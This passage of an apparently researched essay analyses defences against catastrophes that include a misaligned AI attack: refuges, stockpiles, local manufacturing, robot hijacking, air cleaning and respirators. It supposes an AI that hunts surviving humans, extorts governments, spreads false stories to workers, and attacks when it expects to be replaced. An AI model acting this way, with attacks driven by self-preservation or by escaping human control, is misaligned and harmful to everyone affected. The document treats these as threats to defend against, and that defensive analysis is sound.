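| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Benefit, multiplying the first four rows | 0.48% | 0.004% |

The last row is simplified, since the paper used whole probability distributions and also counted smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry. But the row still shows how much the answer depends on the guesses in the third row.

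Both models nevertheless gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparing for a loss of industry than on AI safety, mainly because so little had been spent on that preparation. Past spending on it was estimated at under $100,000, against an expected $3 billion for AI safety. The value of an extra dollar was assumed to be inversely proportional to the total already spent, so the 100,000th dollar does 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth. Once the whole budget had been spent, confidence was 88% in the poll model and only about 50% in Sandberg's.

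A small first grant is therefore much easier to justify than the full programme. The poll respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject, and several of the paper's authors work for ALLFED, which researches these food plans. The paper's online version also states that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

The comparison treats the two dangers as separate, but an AI attack could itself cause the loss of industry. People might also cause it themselves by switching off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, an option Denkenberger and colleagues mention. Money for food plans would then also reduce AI risk by making a shutdown survivable. But the models don't include an attacker that keeps sabotaging the recovery, and in that case the benefit could be much lower than in the table.

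### What a refuge needs

Food plans are meant to keep billions of people alive. Refuges are a backup in case those plans fail, and the people in them have to be able to rebuild without outside help.

A refuge needs enough people to avoid severe inbreeding. If N people have children and all contribute equally, the population loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. With N = 50 it loses about 10% in ten generations, and with N = 500 about 1%. Geneticists often use 50 as a rough minimum for the short term and 500 for the long term. Smaller groups sometimes survive. Fewer than 30 people settled Pitcairn Island in 1790, and some of their descendants still live there.

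Food is fairly easy to stockpile. Five years of dry food for 500 people weighs about 550 tonnes, or 28 lorryloads. Air filters, medicines and spare parts are harder to store for years, and 500 people can't have every skill needed to rebuild an industrial society. A refuge would do better with seeds, hand tools, printed manuals and people who have practised farming, metalwork and basic surgery. Survivors might also find it harder to industrialise than their ancestors did, because people have already used much of the coal and ore that was easy to reach.

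Karim Jebari (2015), in *Existential risks*, argues that refuges suit dangers nobody has foreseen, because they work the same way whatever happens outside. He proposes underground shelters in which people live continuously. Continuous occupation matters if a disease spreads unnoticed. If an island receives 10,000 travellers a day and only one in 100,000 is infected, there is just a 5% chance that no infected person has arrived after 30 days, so closing the border on day 31 is probably too late. People already inside a sealed shelter would still be safe.

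Nick Beckstead (2015) is more sceptical in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some protection. A new refuge makes a difference only if it survives a disaster that would otherwise prevent recovery, and he thinks few disasters meet both conditions. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, see a stronger case. They consider refuges underground, under water and in space, and emphasise independence from the surface, which some disasters could make unusable for years.

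### Islands and sealed buildings

An island country can serve as a refuge without anyone living underground. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 inhabitants on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. The ranking did not account for how quickly a country could close its borders. Boyd and Wilson also suggest considering parts of countries as refuges, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island.

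Their later study of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, again favoured Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. But an island that can feed itself may still depend on imports for much else. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, so unless it had made other arrangements, its tractors would run out of fuel some months after deliveries stopped. Local manufacturing could replace some imports, but not quickly.

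Bioshelters, a smaller version of the same idea, are buildings in which fans push in filtered air, so that air leaks outwards and germs can't drift in. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued that people could convert ordinary houses into bioshelters with cheap filters. A house would need months of food to be useful, because every shopping trip risks infection. It would also need its own power supply to keep the fan running if an attacker combined a pandemic with a blackout.

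### When the attacker looks for survivors

A pandemic or blackout eventually ends, so a refuge has to last only until then. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the people in bunkers and submarines, and the AI that sends them has no reason to leave. If the AI has a 5% chance each year of finding a particular shelter, that shelter has a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years, 8% for 50 years and 0.6% for a century. Ten shelters raise the chance that at least one stays hidden for a century to about 6%, provided the AI has to find each one separately. The extra shelters would not help if the AI got hold of a file listing all their locations.

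Shelters meant to last a long time are also harder to hide. A person needs about 115 watts of food energy. If crops under lamps turned 2% of the electricity into food, which is generous, growing food for 500 people would take about 3 megawatts. Nearly all of that becomes heat that the shelter has to release, and drones could look for it. A shelter that relies on stored food produces far less heat, but its inhabitants must come out when the food is gone.

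People who write about AI takeover often dismiss bunkers because they expect an AI that is able and willing to kill most people to finish the job, so they see few possible outcomes between everyone living and everyone dying. The opposing argument is that finding the last few thousand people might take more effort than the threat they pose would justify. The AI might not bother to look for a group in a remote forest with no electricity, for example. Both arguments are speculative, but if the AI does limit its effort in this way, the people most likely to survive are the ones least able to threaten it. It would have more reason to search for a bunker full of engineers with radios and a plan to retake the power stations.

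| Measure | Harm it caps | Extra steps for the attacker | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Deaths from hunger and missing medicines until the stock runs out | Destroy or discredit the stocks, or keep supply cut for longer | Long outages, pandemics, killing people directly |
| Farming without industry | Famine after years without electricity, if the methods work | Disrupt planting, transport or instructions in many places | The first months, and loss of most industry |
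| Refuge during a pandemic or blackout | Extinction, and perhaps the permanent loss of technical knowledge | Infect or break into each refuge | Almost everything that could happen to people outside |
| Refuge when an AI controls the surface | Extinction, for as long as the refuge stays hidden | Search for survivors, if they are worth the effort | Permanent loss of control |

Stockpiles weaken extortion more than refuges do because they protect the people the attacker is threatening. A refuge for 500 people barely changes the harm to the other 8 billion, so a government that cared about its citizens would have almost as much reason to give in as it would without one. A government with its own bunker might be more willing to refuse, but only because its members would not share the consequences.

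### Whether survival counts as success

For anyone mainly worried about extinction, a few thousand hidden survivors are much better than none. They could have descendants, and the AI's rule might one day end through some failure of its own. But if each year the AI's rule had a 0.1% chance of ending and the survivors had a 5% chance of being found, the AI's rule would end first only about 2% of the time. This outcome still fails the standard of keeping attacks recoverable.

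A bunker is more useful against an AI in the first days, while the AI still needs machines that people can reach. The occupants then have to stay hidden only long enough to act, rather than for a century. A few dozen people with food, a generator, paper maps of the data centres and power stations, and the authority to shut them down could stay underground for a month and still affect the outcome. They would also need a way to reach the switches, or someone outside who would follow their orders. Governments have long kept shelters of this kind for nuclear war, though Gruetzemacher doubts that their existing plans would cope with a nationwide crisis.

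## Local manufacturing and its dual use

People in a refuge or a blacked-out city use up their stores, and their pumps break. Local manufacturing, in which many small workshops make goods near the people who need them, can keep replacing what they lose. Its output counts as continuing supply in the formula for days of cover. For example, a region that uses 100,000 respirators a day and has 3 million in store would run out in 30 days. If workshops made 40,000 a day, the store would last 50 days, and if they made 100,000 a day, it would never run out.

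Workshops can't start at full speed, so the region still needs a stockpile of respirators. If output climbs steadily over 60 days from zero to the 100,000 a day the region needs, it uses up 3 million stored respirators in that time. If the stockpile holds only that many, an attacker who delays the start by 20 days leaves the region 2 million short.

### What goes into a respirator

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, often by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. Novak, Loy and colleagues (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of 3D printed face shields and masks during COVID-19*, ran 31 mask designs shared online through printing software. The median design would take 4 hours 29 minutes to print on a desktop printer costing under $1,000, and the plastic would cost between $0.96 and $3.90 a mask.

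Local 3D printing can make a mask's shell but not its filter. The OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak* attributes the 2020 shortage mainly to a surge in demand. The main bottleneck among the inputs was the filter layer, a fabric of fine, electrically charged plastic fibres called melt-blown polypropylene. Few companies make it because the machinery is heavy and expensive. Martelly, Li and Shimada (2021), in *Moldable Mask*, cut filters from factory-made N95 respirators, each of which supplied enough for two printed masks. Their design stretches the supply of filter material but still depends on factories to make it.

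| Input | What a region can supply itself | What still comes from a few places |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Files saved before the internet failed | Evidence that the design works |
| Machine | Printers already in workshops and schools | Motors and control chips for repairs |
| Shell | Some recycled plastic | Most of the plastic thread that printers use |
| Filter | Almost nothing | Melt-blown fabric and the machines that make it |
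| Electricity | Power from a grid island | Fuel, if the island relies on it |
| Skills | Printer operators | People trained to test how well a mask seals |

Electricity is a minor problem. The 190 or so printers needed to make 1,000 shells a day draw about 100 watts each, or 19 kilowatts in total. But production needs every input, so an attacker can stop it by cutting off any one of them, and would choose the filter.

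A pipe fitting is much easier to make, since it needs no filter and anyone can see whether it leaks. RAND's *Four Ways 3D Printing May Threaten Security* (2018) describes how, after the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the aid group Field Ready used a 3D printer on a pickup truck to make a fitting for a camp's leaking water pipe. The fitting was still holding months later.

### What printers produced in 2020

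*Assessing the Role of Additive Manufacturing* (2021), by the American 3D-printing institute America Makes, estimates that US printers made 38 million face shield parts, 12 million nasal swabs, 241,000 mask parts and 116,000 ventilator parts between 15 February and 15 July 2020. If each mask needed three parts, the median in Novak and colleagues' sample, the mask parts were enough for about 80,000 masks. Officials expected a severe pandemic to require 9.6 million N95s a day, so 80,000 masks would have met about 12 minutes of demand, or more if people reused them.

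Speed was the main obstacle. A printer that never stops makes about five mask shells a day. According to the OECD, a factory line usually makes 35 to 200 surgical masks a minute. At 100 a minute, one line matches the output of 27,000 printers. This comparison slightly overstates the factories' advantage, because respirators are harder to make than surgical masks. Most of the extra supply came from converting large plants. China went from making 20 million masks a day in January 2020 to 116 million by the end of February, with car and phone makers joining in.

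The OECD concluded that it would be "excessively costly" for every country to build enough capacity to meet crisis demand along the whole supply chain. It suggested combining stockpiles, advance agreements with companies to convert their production lines, and open trade. An AI attacker could disrupt trade, but the agreements would still help, especially if companies had practised converting their lines.

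Printers were better at filling the gap before ordinary manufacturers expanded production. America Makes found that printed supplies often arrived weeks or months earlier, although the plastic thread for printing ran short too. Printed swabs and face shields did well because they mainly need the right shape. Masks also have to seal against a face, and many printed ones didn't. One study covered by *A systematic review of passing fit testing of the masks and respirators* concluded that leaks made its printed masks unsuitable for clinics. Ten of 13 people passed a fit test with Martelly and colleagues' mask after softening it in hot water to match their faces.

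Dalla, Shinde and colleagues (2021), in *3D-printed snorkel mask adapter for failed N95 fit tests*, got the best result by printing only the piece that connects a shop-bought snorkel mask to a medical filter, so the parts that had to seal and filter were factory-made. All 22 wearers passed the fit test, though each had failed it with other equipment.

Hospitals were reluctant to use uncertified equipment. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to assess designs and for the National Institutes of Health to post them online. The partners identified a few designs for emergency clinical use, and only with the specified printer and material. *The Unprecedented Role of 3D Printing Technology in Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a good reason for this restriction: the same file can give different results on different machines. A region that wants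 to rely on printed parts should therefore test its designs on its own machines in advance. The hospital network described in *Integrated 3D printing solution to mitigate shortages of airway consumables* attributes part of its success to already having a printing laboratory.

### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine has had longer to build up local production, and has done so under missile attack. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed 21 manufacturers and military workshop staff in late 2025. They report that the country has more than 900 makers of uncrewed systems, up from several dozen in 2022. Output of small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera rose from several thousand in 2022 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

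Ukrainian firms make most of the frames and antennas, which need little money or expertise. They make a smaller share of more complicated parts, and motors, electronics and optics come largely from abroad. These are the manufacturers' own estimates, in a report that argues for more state support, but they are consistent with *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), an independent study for the British defence institute RUSI. It finds that China dominates the production of permanent magnets for motors, older types of chip, and sensors. Some non-Chinese substitutes cost up to ten times as much.

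Ukraine's dependence on China is falling, though. Kyiv Post puts the Chinese share of parts at about 38% by 2025, down from nearly all of them in 2022. In March 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* cited a New York Times report that the country could now build drones with no parts imported from China. Building some that way is much easier than building 200,000 a month, and a Ukrainian motor may still contain foreign magnets. Ukraine also needed four years of war and heavy demand to get this far, with its Western borders open throughout. People would probably have less time against an AI that had prepared its attack.

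### Medicines, chips and the price of being small

In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a refrigerator-sized machine that could produce hundreds to thousands of doses a day of any of four common drugs. It used continuous manufacture, in which ingredients flow through linked steps instead of being held in large tanks between them. But the machine needs chemical ingredients, and much of the world's supply comes from a few large plants in China and India. If those plants stopped production, the machine could run only until its local stock of ingredients ran out.

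Small plants also cost more per dose. Chemical engineers often estimate that the cost of building a plant grows with its capacity raised to the power of 0.6. A plant a tenth the size then costs about a quarter as much to build, so the building cost per dose is 2.5 times as high. At a hundredth of the size, it is 6.3 times as high. Continuous equipment can reduce this extra cost because it is compact, but the costs of staff, testing and inspection don't shrink in proportion to plant size either.

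*Industrial applications of 3D printing to scale-up production of COVID-19-related medical equipment* concludes that 3D printing is not yet a viable alternative to factories for mass production, partly because its materials are expensive. In *Additive Manufacturing in 2040*, a forecast for RAND, Johnston, Smith and Irwin (2018) expected printing to suit products that are complicated, customised or needed in remote places, and factories to keep making products such as toothbrushes. They also note that printers can make replacements for parts whose original manufacturer has closed, which helps keep equipment such as old water pumps running.

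Experts interviewed in 2017 guessed that 3D printers would make between 5% and about 50% of goods within ten years. CSIS's *Achieving an Additive Manufacturing Breakthrough* puts the 3D printing industry at several billion dollars a year, against more than $15 trillion for manufacturing worldwide, so even the lowest guess now looks far too high.

No workshop can make modern chips. A leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion and relies on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A pump controller can use a much older chip, but older chips also come from specialised plants.

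The inputs that are hardest to make are often the easiest to store. A million simple control chips at one gram each weigh one tonne. A ten-day antibiotic course of 1.5 grams a day needs 15 grams of active ingredient, so a million courses need 15 tonnes, less than one lorryload. A region could stockpile chips, drug ingredients and filter fabric, and make the bulkier inputs itself. It would still need to replace the drug ingredients before they expire.

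### Fewer purchases, fewer records

Local manufacturing is dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. Ukraine's workshops are the clearest example because they mostly make weapons.

An attacker that has to buy its equipment risks a supplier becoming suspicious and reporting it. Suppose it needs ten items, and each supplier has a 10% chance of doing so. The attacker then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting all ten unreported. If a workshop can make seven of them, the attacker has to buy only three, and the chance rises to 73%. Johnston and colleagues warned that when groups make their own equipment, police and intelligence agencies have fewer shipments to intercept, and an attack may be the first sign of a new capability.

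The forecast opens with an invented story in which a radical group prints dozens of explosive drones in 2039. Ukraine has since shown that small workshops can produce drones in vast numbers, though they buy most of the motors and electronics. Johnston and colleagues also expected that printers might soon copy themselves, which would make controls at the point of sale useless. That has not happened. Hobby printers can make many of their own plastic parts, but their owners still have to buy the rest.

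RAND suggested requiring owners to register 3D printers, adding a traceable tag to printed objects and limiting supplies of dangerous raw materials. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney asked the Chinese company Creality to fit its printers with software that blocks gun designs, and New York legislators have proposed background checks for buyers. Critics say that owners can replace a printer's software, and that many gun parts look like ordinary brackets and tubes. Material controls are harder to evade. Johnston and colleagues point out that most weapons don't need exotic materials, but explosives are still much harder to obtain than plastic.

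Making DNA locally raises the same question with more at stake. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so the company no longer sees each order. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy these machines only from makers that screen sequences and customers. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it.

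If a synthesiser checks each sequence with its maker's server, the maker can update the screening list and keep records, but when the network fails the machine must either stop working or run without screening. If the synthesiser does the checking itself, its owner has plenty of time to tamper with it. Synthesisers also need chemical supplies from specialised firms, which gives those firms a chance to notice misuse that screening misses.

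The same concentrated supply can thus leave defenders vulnerable and make attackers easier to screen out. Many independent sources of synthesis chemicals would make laboratories more resilient but screening less reliable.

### Robots as factory workers

Buterin suggests in *My response to AI 2027* that a robot economy could make many more goods locally, without global supply chains. He introduces the list containing this idea as "full science fiction", and the goods are mostly defences against disease. He is answering a scenario in which factories cover the prairies by 2030, and he can fairly say that defenders in such a world would have good factories too. But their robots would also have to make chips, magnets and drug ingredients, and the Ukrainian experience suggests that these are the last goods to be made locally.

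A robot economy would also weaken one restraint on a misaligned attacker, its need for people to keep factories and power stations running. If robots could make spare parts and repair each other, the attacker would have much less reason to wait. Workshops run by people don't create this problem, at least while the people can refuse to work.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. Their worst cases involve sabotage. In one, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while others block the roads and railways. Repairs could then be slow because robots have taken over the jobs and few trained people remain. An AI could also use hijacked robots to make things for itself.

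The paper mainly recommends giving a robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Robots could accept software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, and have too little computing power to run a powerful AI model. Governments might also ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

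Some of these ideas conflict. The paper also proposes a mandatory encrypted radio link that would let people steer or stop a robot, and a hijacker would try to use it. Updating by cable does not help if the attacker has already altered the update at the manufacturer. Vermeer and colleagues concede that most restrictions would have an economic cost and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

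### Which machines, designs and connections

An attacker can also sabotage what a workshop makes. In 2016, university researchers hacked a desktop computer and changed the design file for a drone propeller. The printed propeller looked flawless, and the drone flew normally for 1 minute 43 seconds before the propeller broke apart.

A signed design would have exposed that change. It carries a digital code that shows who approved the file and whether anyone has altered it since. But a signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the printer or the person who approves designs. Testing finished parts is a useful second check because it examines the part itself instead of the file. If one part in ten is weak and a test reliably reveals it, testing 20 parts chosen at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. The test has to last long enough, though, since the drone propeller would have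 passed a one-minute trial.

| Choice | What defenders gain | What an attacker gains | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machine | It can make whatever breaks next | It can make weapon parts too | Staffed workshops that keep records |
| Single-purpose machine | High output, with little to misuse | A small number of obvious targets | Filter fabric, common medicines |
| Open design | Anyone can adapt it and look for flaws | It can study the design or spread faulty copies | Pipe fittings and other parts that users can test |
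| Signed design | Altered files fail the check | A stolen signing key puts one flaw in every workshop | Parts whose failure could kill |
| Offline control | Hijacking needs access to the machine | Nobody outside sees what the machine makes | Most workshops in an emergency |
| Networked control | Quick updates and remote checks | One flaw may open many machines | Equipment that needs outside screening |

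Strict signing would slow the adaptation that makes local workshops valuable. Ukrainian military workshops change their drones weekly to cope with Russian jamming, and would struggle if each change needed approval from a distant office. Repair crews would probably be better off with a library of signed designs for critical parts and freedom to improvise on the rest.

### When dispersal helps the attacker more

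Defenders usually need large quantities of many things, while an attacker may need only a small amount of one. A workshop that makes 5% of a city's medicines barely changes how long the city can hold out, but 5% of an ordinary workshop's output may be plenty for an attacker. Dispersing manufacturing is therefore most dangerous where a small quantity of a product can do great harm.

Local manufacturing limits the harm that builds up over weeks or months as seals, filters and medicines run out. To cause that harm anyway, an attacker has to hit many workshops or stop the delivery of an input they share. Attackers can still use methods that kill faster than workshops can respond, and the workshops themselves make some attacks easier.

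A rough calculation shows how the gains and losses can combine. Suppose an attacker is considering two attacks that each need the ten items above. In the first, it wrecks a city's water pumps and has to keep them broken until people give in, which works 80% of the time without workshops and 30% with them. In the second, it attacks the city with home-made drones, which works 60% of the time either way. The last column assumes that suppliers watch the three remaining purchases more closely, catching 30% of suspicious ones instead of 10%.

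| Attack | No workshops | Workshops | Workshops and closer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the pumps | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Use home-made drones | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Attacker's best chance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The workshops make the pump attack less likely to succeed, as intended. But the attacker switches to drones, and its best chance of success rises from 0.28 to 0.44. An AI with something to lose attacks when that chance exceeds 0.40, so the workshops provoke an attack. Closer checks on three purchases bring the chance below the original 0.28. An AI that expects to be replaced has a threshold of 0.05 and attacks in all three cases, whether there are no workshops, workshops alone, or workshops with the closer checks.

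On this reasoning, a country should spread the ability to make pump parts and bandages widely, and stockpile the inputs that workshops can't make. It should be much more reluctant to spread benchtop DNA synthesisers, because few hospitals need to make their own DNA during a blackout. Some vaccines start from synthetic DNA, but a few guarded sites could supply the vaccine makers.

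## Defences that work against unknown pathogens

Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a new virus's genome, but testing, making and delivering it take far longer. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) points out that American and G7 plans call for a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. But the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected about a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans 100 days after scientists sequenced it in November 2021. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) report that developing the first COVID-19 vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days.

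Omicron is an imperfect comparison, because many people already had some immunity and few expected to die of it. People would probably stay at home if something much deadlier were spreading, which would slow it down. But an attacker could release a pathogen in several countries at once, and none of them would get the weeks of warning that most countries had in early 2020. If the attacker released several pathogens, each would need its own vaccines and new drugs, with separate trials and production lines.

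Pathogen-agnostic defences protect against infection without anyone needing to know which pathogen is spreading. An air filter, for example, traps particles whatever virus they carry. These defences can be in place before an attack, and they give vaccine makers time to develop a vaccine.

### How fast an outbreak grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. When R is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

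The effects of defences that act on different steps of transmission multiply. If cleaner air halves the chance that a contact leads to infection and testing halves the number of contacts, R falls to a quarter. The table shows how long an outbreak takes to grow from 1,000 cases to 10 million, assuming each round of infection takes four days and nobody is immune.

| R | Days from 1,000 cases to 10 million |
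|---|---|
| 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 91 |
| 1.2 | 202 |
| Below 1 | Never |

Cutting R from 3 to 1.5 gives vaccine makers almost two more months, although it does not stop the outbreak. Cutting it from 15 to 7.5 gives them only about five more days. Defences that are good enough for a disease like COVID-19 may therefore make little difference against one that spreads like measles.

Even an R below 1 doesn't protect people completely from an attacker. If R is 0.83, each person infected in the original release leads on average to about six cases, counting that person. An attacker can start more outbreaks, but the number of cases depends on how many people the attacker can infect directly.

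### Cleaner air

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change means that a volume of fresh or filtered air equal to the volume of the room has passed through it. If an infected person keeps breathing out virus at a steady rate, the amount in well-mixed air settles at a level that is inversely proportional to the number of air changes. Adding *a* air changes to a room that already has *v* leaves this share of the virus:

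*v* / (*v* + *a*)

A portable air cleaner adds about 6 to 15 air changes an hour in a small room. If the room already has three, the cleaner cuts the virus in the air to between a third and a sixth of its previous level. Aircraft have more than 20 air changes an hour while the ventilation is running, which may explain why passengers rarely caught COVID-19 on board. Esvelt notes that ventilating ordinary buildings at the same rate as aircraft would be expensive and often noisy.

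Removing virus from the air usually reduces infections by a smaller percentage than it reduces the virus. In the standard model of airborne infection, the chance of catching a disease is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is proportional to the amount of virus a person breathes in. If *d* is 3 for someone who spends a day in a classroom, their chance of infection is 95%. Removing 92% of the virus lowers *d* to 0.24 and the chance to 21%. The chance of infection falls 4.5-fold, while the amount of virus falls more than twelvefold. For short contacts, where the chance is already low, the two reductions are nearly the same.

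### Far-ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light can kill germs without moving any air. Conventional germicidal lamps emit 254-nanometre light, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the space above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres. Proteins in the outermost layer of the skin and in the tear film absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room.

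Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues tested far-UVC lamps in a sealed room of 32 cubic metres with three air changes an hour (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). They sprayed bacteria into the air continuously and sampled it for 50 minutes before switching on five ceiling lamps. At a strength within the American guideline for skin exposure, the lamps reduced live bacteria by 98.4%, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have. Near the much stricter international limit, the reduction was 92%, equivalent to 35 extra air changes an hour. The bacteria were harder to kill than airborne flu viruses and coronaviruses, so the lamps would probably do better against those viruses.

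Far-UVC light also reduced airborne virus in a room that people were using. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) put four lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages and measured an airborne mouse virus. Their institution, Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that the lamps removed 99.8% of the infectious virus, compared with the roughly 66% the team had expected.

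Results from trials that counted infections in people are much less impressive. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. They recorded 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. That 9% reduction could easily have been due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. A later analysis of the trend over the whole period found 12% fewer infections a week, but the team had not planned it in advance.

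The devices treated air in corridors and dining rooms, so residents could still infect each other in their bedrooms or catch something from the staff who washed and dressed them. The trial therefore does not show that ultraviolet light fails to kill viruses. But pandemics would also spread in bedrooms and through personal care. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and the result makes an effect that large very unlikely for devices used like this.

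A Danish trial of far-UVC found a much larger effect, but its results are hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms than in the homes without lamps. They were only 31% lower in the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, a difference that could be due to chance, although this home should have benefited at least as much. The trial was not randomised, and the home with the 88% reduction was cleaned daily, more often than most of the others. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary and suggest a randomised trial.

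Better evidence may come soon. The protocol *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices have hidden filters that block the light, so neither residents nor staff know which ones work. The trial's second winter was due to end in April 2026. A trial register run by Veeva lists a similar Canadian study of far-UVC in three homes, with dummy lamps in half of the neighbourhoods.

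Safety limits also restrict how much the lamps can do. The international limit is 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours, while the American guideline allows 478 for skin. A 2025 review, *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, found no acute harm to skin or eyes in the studies it covers, but few people have lived under these lamps for years. The light can also set off chemical reactions that produce ozone and fine particles, so Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested lamps in a conference room with little ventilation for *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*. Buonanno and colleagues found no measurable change in ozone or particles, and the first ozone readings in the Danish homes were below the instrument's detection limit.

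Cost is a bigger obstacle for now. Esvelt estimated that suitable lamps in 2022 cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor, so covering all of it at that price would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. Light-emitting diodes could be far cheaper, but Esvelt estimated that their efficiency would first have to improve at least 50-fold. Covering only hospitals, power-station control rooms and food depots would cost much less, and those are the places that matter most to a country under attack.

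### Respirators for the people who keep things running

Unlike lamps, which protect buildings, respirators protect people wherever they go. Gopal and colleagues worry most about the workers who deliver food, water, power and policing. In their "Wildfire" scenario, a visibly deadly disease spreads so easily that too many of these workers die or refuse to work. Families who run out of food or water then have to leave home, which spreads the disease further, and society collapses.

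Those workers would not feel safe for long in ordinary masks. Gopal and colleagues cite measurements in which N95s blocked only 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. The table assumes that an unprotected worker has a 5% daily chance of infection, and that this chance falls in proportion to the amount of virus breathed in.

| Protection | Daily risk | Chance of infection within 60 days |
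|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| N95 that blocks 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Respirator that cuts exposure 25-fold | 0.2% | 11% |
| Respirator that removes 99.97% | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

Gopal and colleagues want something like a powered respirator, which uses a small fan to push filtered air into a hood or mask, so that air leaks outwards and nobody has to check the seal. They estimate that breathing only air from a high-grade (HEPA) filter cuts the risk nearly 10,000-fold, but that figure describes the filter more than the whole device. Under American workplace rules, a loose-fitting powered respirator is rated at only a 25-fold reduction, because people bend, talk and lift the hood.

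Powered respirators are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues propose aiming for one that costs about $200 and that people could wear all day without training. Esvelt thinks engineers could build it without any fundamental advance. A reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters is cheaper, and the grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie favours stockpiling these. Gopal and colleagues object that, without a fit test, most users would not get even a tenfold reduction in exposure. They also cite evidence that more than 90% of people who wear tightly sealed masks for long periods get headaches or skin problems.

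Both sides have a point, because the two devices serve different purposes. A mask that blocks 80% of particles could slow an outbreak considerably if most people wore it, but it would not reliably protect a nurse or lorry driver who meets infected people every day.

Esvelt estimates that workers in food, water, warehousing, delivery, energy and policing make up 4.6% of the US population. Adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the share to just over 10%. At $200 per person, protective equipment would cost about $3 billion for the smaller group of roughly 16 million people and about $7 billion for the larger one. The 750 million N95s in the US stockpile in January 2022 would have lasted the smaller group 48 days at one mask each a day.

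A country can reduce the number of respirators it needs by letting people work alone. Gopal and colleagues think that someone who repairs cables outdoors, or enters a room several hours after the last person left, can do without one. Powered respirators need charging every day, so if an attacker combined a blackout with a pandemic, workers would need spare batteries or somewhere to recharge, such as a depot on a section of the grid that can run on its own.

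Workers also have to believe the equipment works. An AI could fill their phones with invented stories of people who wore it and still infected their children. Gopal and colleagues recommend starting awareness campaigns well before the next pandemic, ideally with trusted community leaders and public figures, so that people have confidence in what scientists tell them.

### Finding a pathogen nobody knows

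Most tests look for a known genetic sequence, so they miss a new pathogen. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, usually wastewater from a city, an airport or an aircraft. Software then looks for fragments that become exponentially more common. Esvelt argues that any pathogen able to cause a pandemic must leave this pattern, whether or not it is making anyone ill.

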